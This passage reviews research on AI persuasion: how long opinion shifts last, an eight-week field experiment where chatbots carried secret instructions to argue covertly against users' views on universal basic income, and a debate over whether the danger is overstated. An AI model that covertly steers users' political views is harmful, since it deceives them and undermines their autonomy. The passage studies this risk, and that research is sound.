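Style has shown little influence on actions so far. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people gave slightly more to a charity when its chatbot sounded pessimistic, but the effect was small and only marginally significant. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found that an AI writing tool added to the petition site Change.org changed the petitions' text but not how they fared.

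### How long a change of opinion lasts

Persuasive effects fade, but estimates of how fast vary. In the UK conversation experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Conversations with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories had a more lasting effect. According to Linch, they reduced belief by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

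Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, contacting their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of those who had discussed policy issues rated their opinions again.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

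About 14% of the AI's effect remained. That is small, but it is some evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since such answers probably wouldn't last for months. In the donation experiment, when people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers measurably influenced how much they gave.

The two sets of UK results suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect kept shrinking to 39% of its size each month, less than 1% would be left after five months. But the studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

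Persuasion by AI doesn't seem to fade faster than persuasion by humans. At follow-up, the AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). Opinions formed with less thought tend to be less stable, so the AI's effect might have faded faster if its long, rapid messages had worked mainly by crowding out objections.

It is much harder to find out whether a particular feature of the text makes a change last. If only 14% of the information prompt's 2.29-point advantage survived, the difference would be about 0.3 points, and an experiment would need more than 30,000 people per prompt to detect it reliably. Repetition is similarly hard to study. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but that detecting a build-up from several doses of partisan media would require an unrealistic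 number of people.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In everyday use, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and they rarely ask it to change their mind about politics. To test what a chatbot could do under those conditions, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, although the study paid participants.

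After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

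The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069). The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on basic income, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

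The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when many of the covert arguments were already days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the UK, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

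### Why the covert arguments did so little

The models were able to persuade people in a test before the launch, where one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The explanation must therefore lie in what reached people and how it reached them.

Part of the reason is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations in the covert group. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income partly because it relates to everyday subjects. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations and ordinary questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3%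 for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

To estimate the effect on the people the arguments reached, the researchers divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who received at least one argument. In a second analysis, they looked at people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey.

| Group | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
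|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
| Those the arguments reached | 0.068 |
| Those the arguments reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Failure to reach people therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the passage of time perhaps for another factor of two. The remaining gap, between a recent covert argument and an open conversation, is a factor of about two and a half. The third row is the least reliable, because the people in it selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.

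Some of this remaining gap may be due to how much of the argument people saw. The sentences that named basic income added up to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People reached by the covert arguments had between two and three such conversations on average, so they saw roughly 150 of these words over eight weeks. That is about 70% of the open chat's total, but the estimated effect on them was only a fifth as large. The real difference in how much argument people saw was probably larger than these counts suggest, because the open chat would also have contained many sentences that argued for the policy without naming it.

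Velez and colleagues found no sign that more persuasive conversations produced a larger effect. They used earlier conversations to predict how often each person would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. The test was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. If the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, it would rise by about 0.014 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted openings, and the interval for the actual rise, −0.045 to 0.038, includes that value.

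Indirect argument and divided attention are the remaining explanations. Someone who wants help with a budget may skim past a remark about basic income, and has little reason to raise an objection that the chatbot could answer. An earlier pilot on the same service gives this some support. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The persuasion was hidden here too, but social media was the subject of the conversation. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

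The pilot was about a different issue, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from indirectness. A direct test would give people the same argument about basic income, either as an aside or as the main subject, and measure its effect after the same delay.

### Is the danger overstated?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots threaten democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. A more forceful attempt would also be easier to notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they hadn't used it significantly less during the study.

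Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the difficult one. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and others that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign between a quarter and a half of its costs, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

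Tadepalli (2026) goes further, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experimental results haven't carried over to the real world at all. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. Linch gives more weight to this apparent lack of impact than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader.

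The absence of visible effects is only limited evidence that chatbots have little influence, because nobody could trace a one-point shift in an election result to them. Linch also points out that experiments may understate what models can do, partly because researchers face ethical limits that a malicious user would ignore.

The other reading is that the experiments measure persuasiveness correctly but leave out exposure. Tappin, who worked on several of the UK experiments, makes this argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In a hypothetical population of a million, a conversation that moves 20,000 people by 10 points shifts average opinion by 0.2 points. A weaker message that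 moves everyone by 1 point shifts it five times as far.

By the same arithmetic, an openly persuasive chatbot would need to draw only about one person in ten into a conversation to match the covert one's average effect across everybody. On this view, the small field result reflects how people used chatbots in 2026 and could change if their habits do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and nearly 6% involved politics and social issues more broadly. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even a small share can mean a great many conversations.

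People can also encounter AI persuasion without opening a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, and that some reportedly now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. If the voter replies, the exchange is more like the conversations in the experiments than a passing remark about basic income is.

The field experiment supports the first reading for one kind of threat, a company that quietly adds a cautious instruction to its chatbot. It is less informative about a company that trains a model to persuade, or a campaign that contacts voters directly. Persuasion may also have been easier than in ordinary use, partly because few Americans hold firm views on the issue and participants were paid to have regular conversations. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, but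 warn that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely more on AI. They recommend that future studies measure how often persuasive content reaches users, and that independent auditors check whether a chatbot has begun to give more political answers to the same questions.
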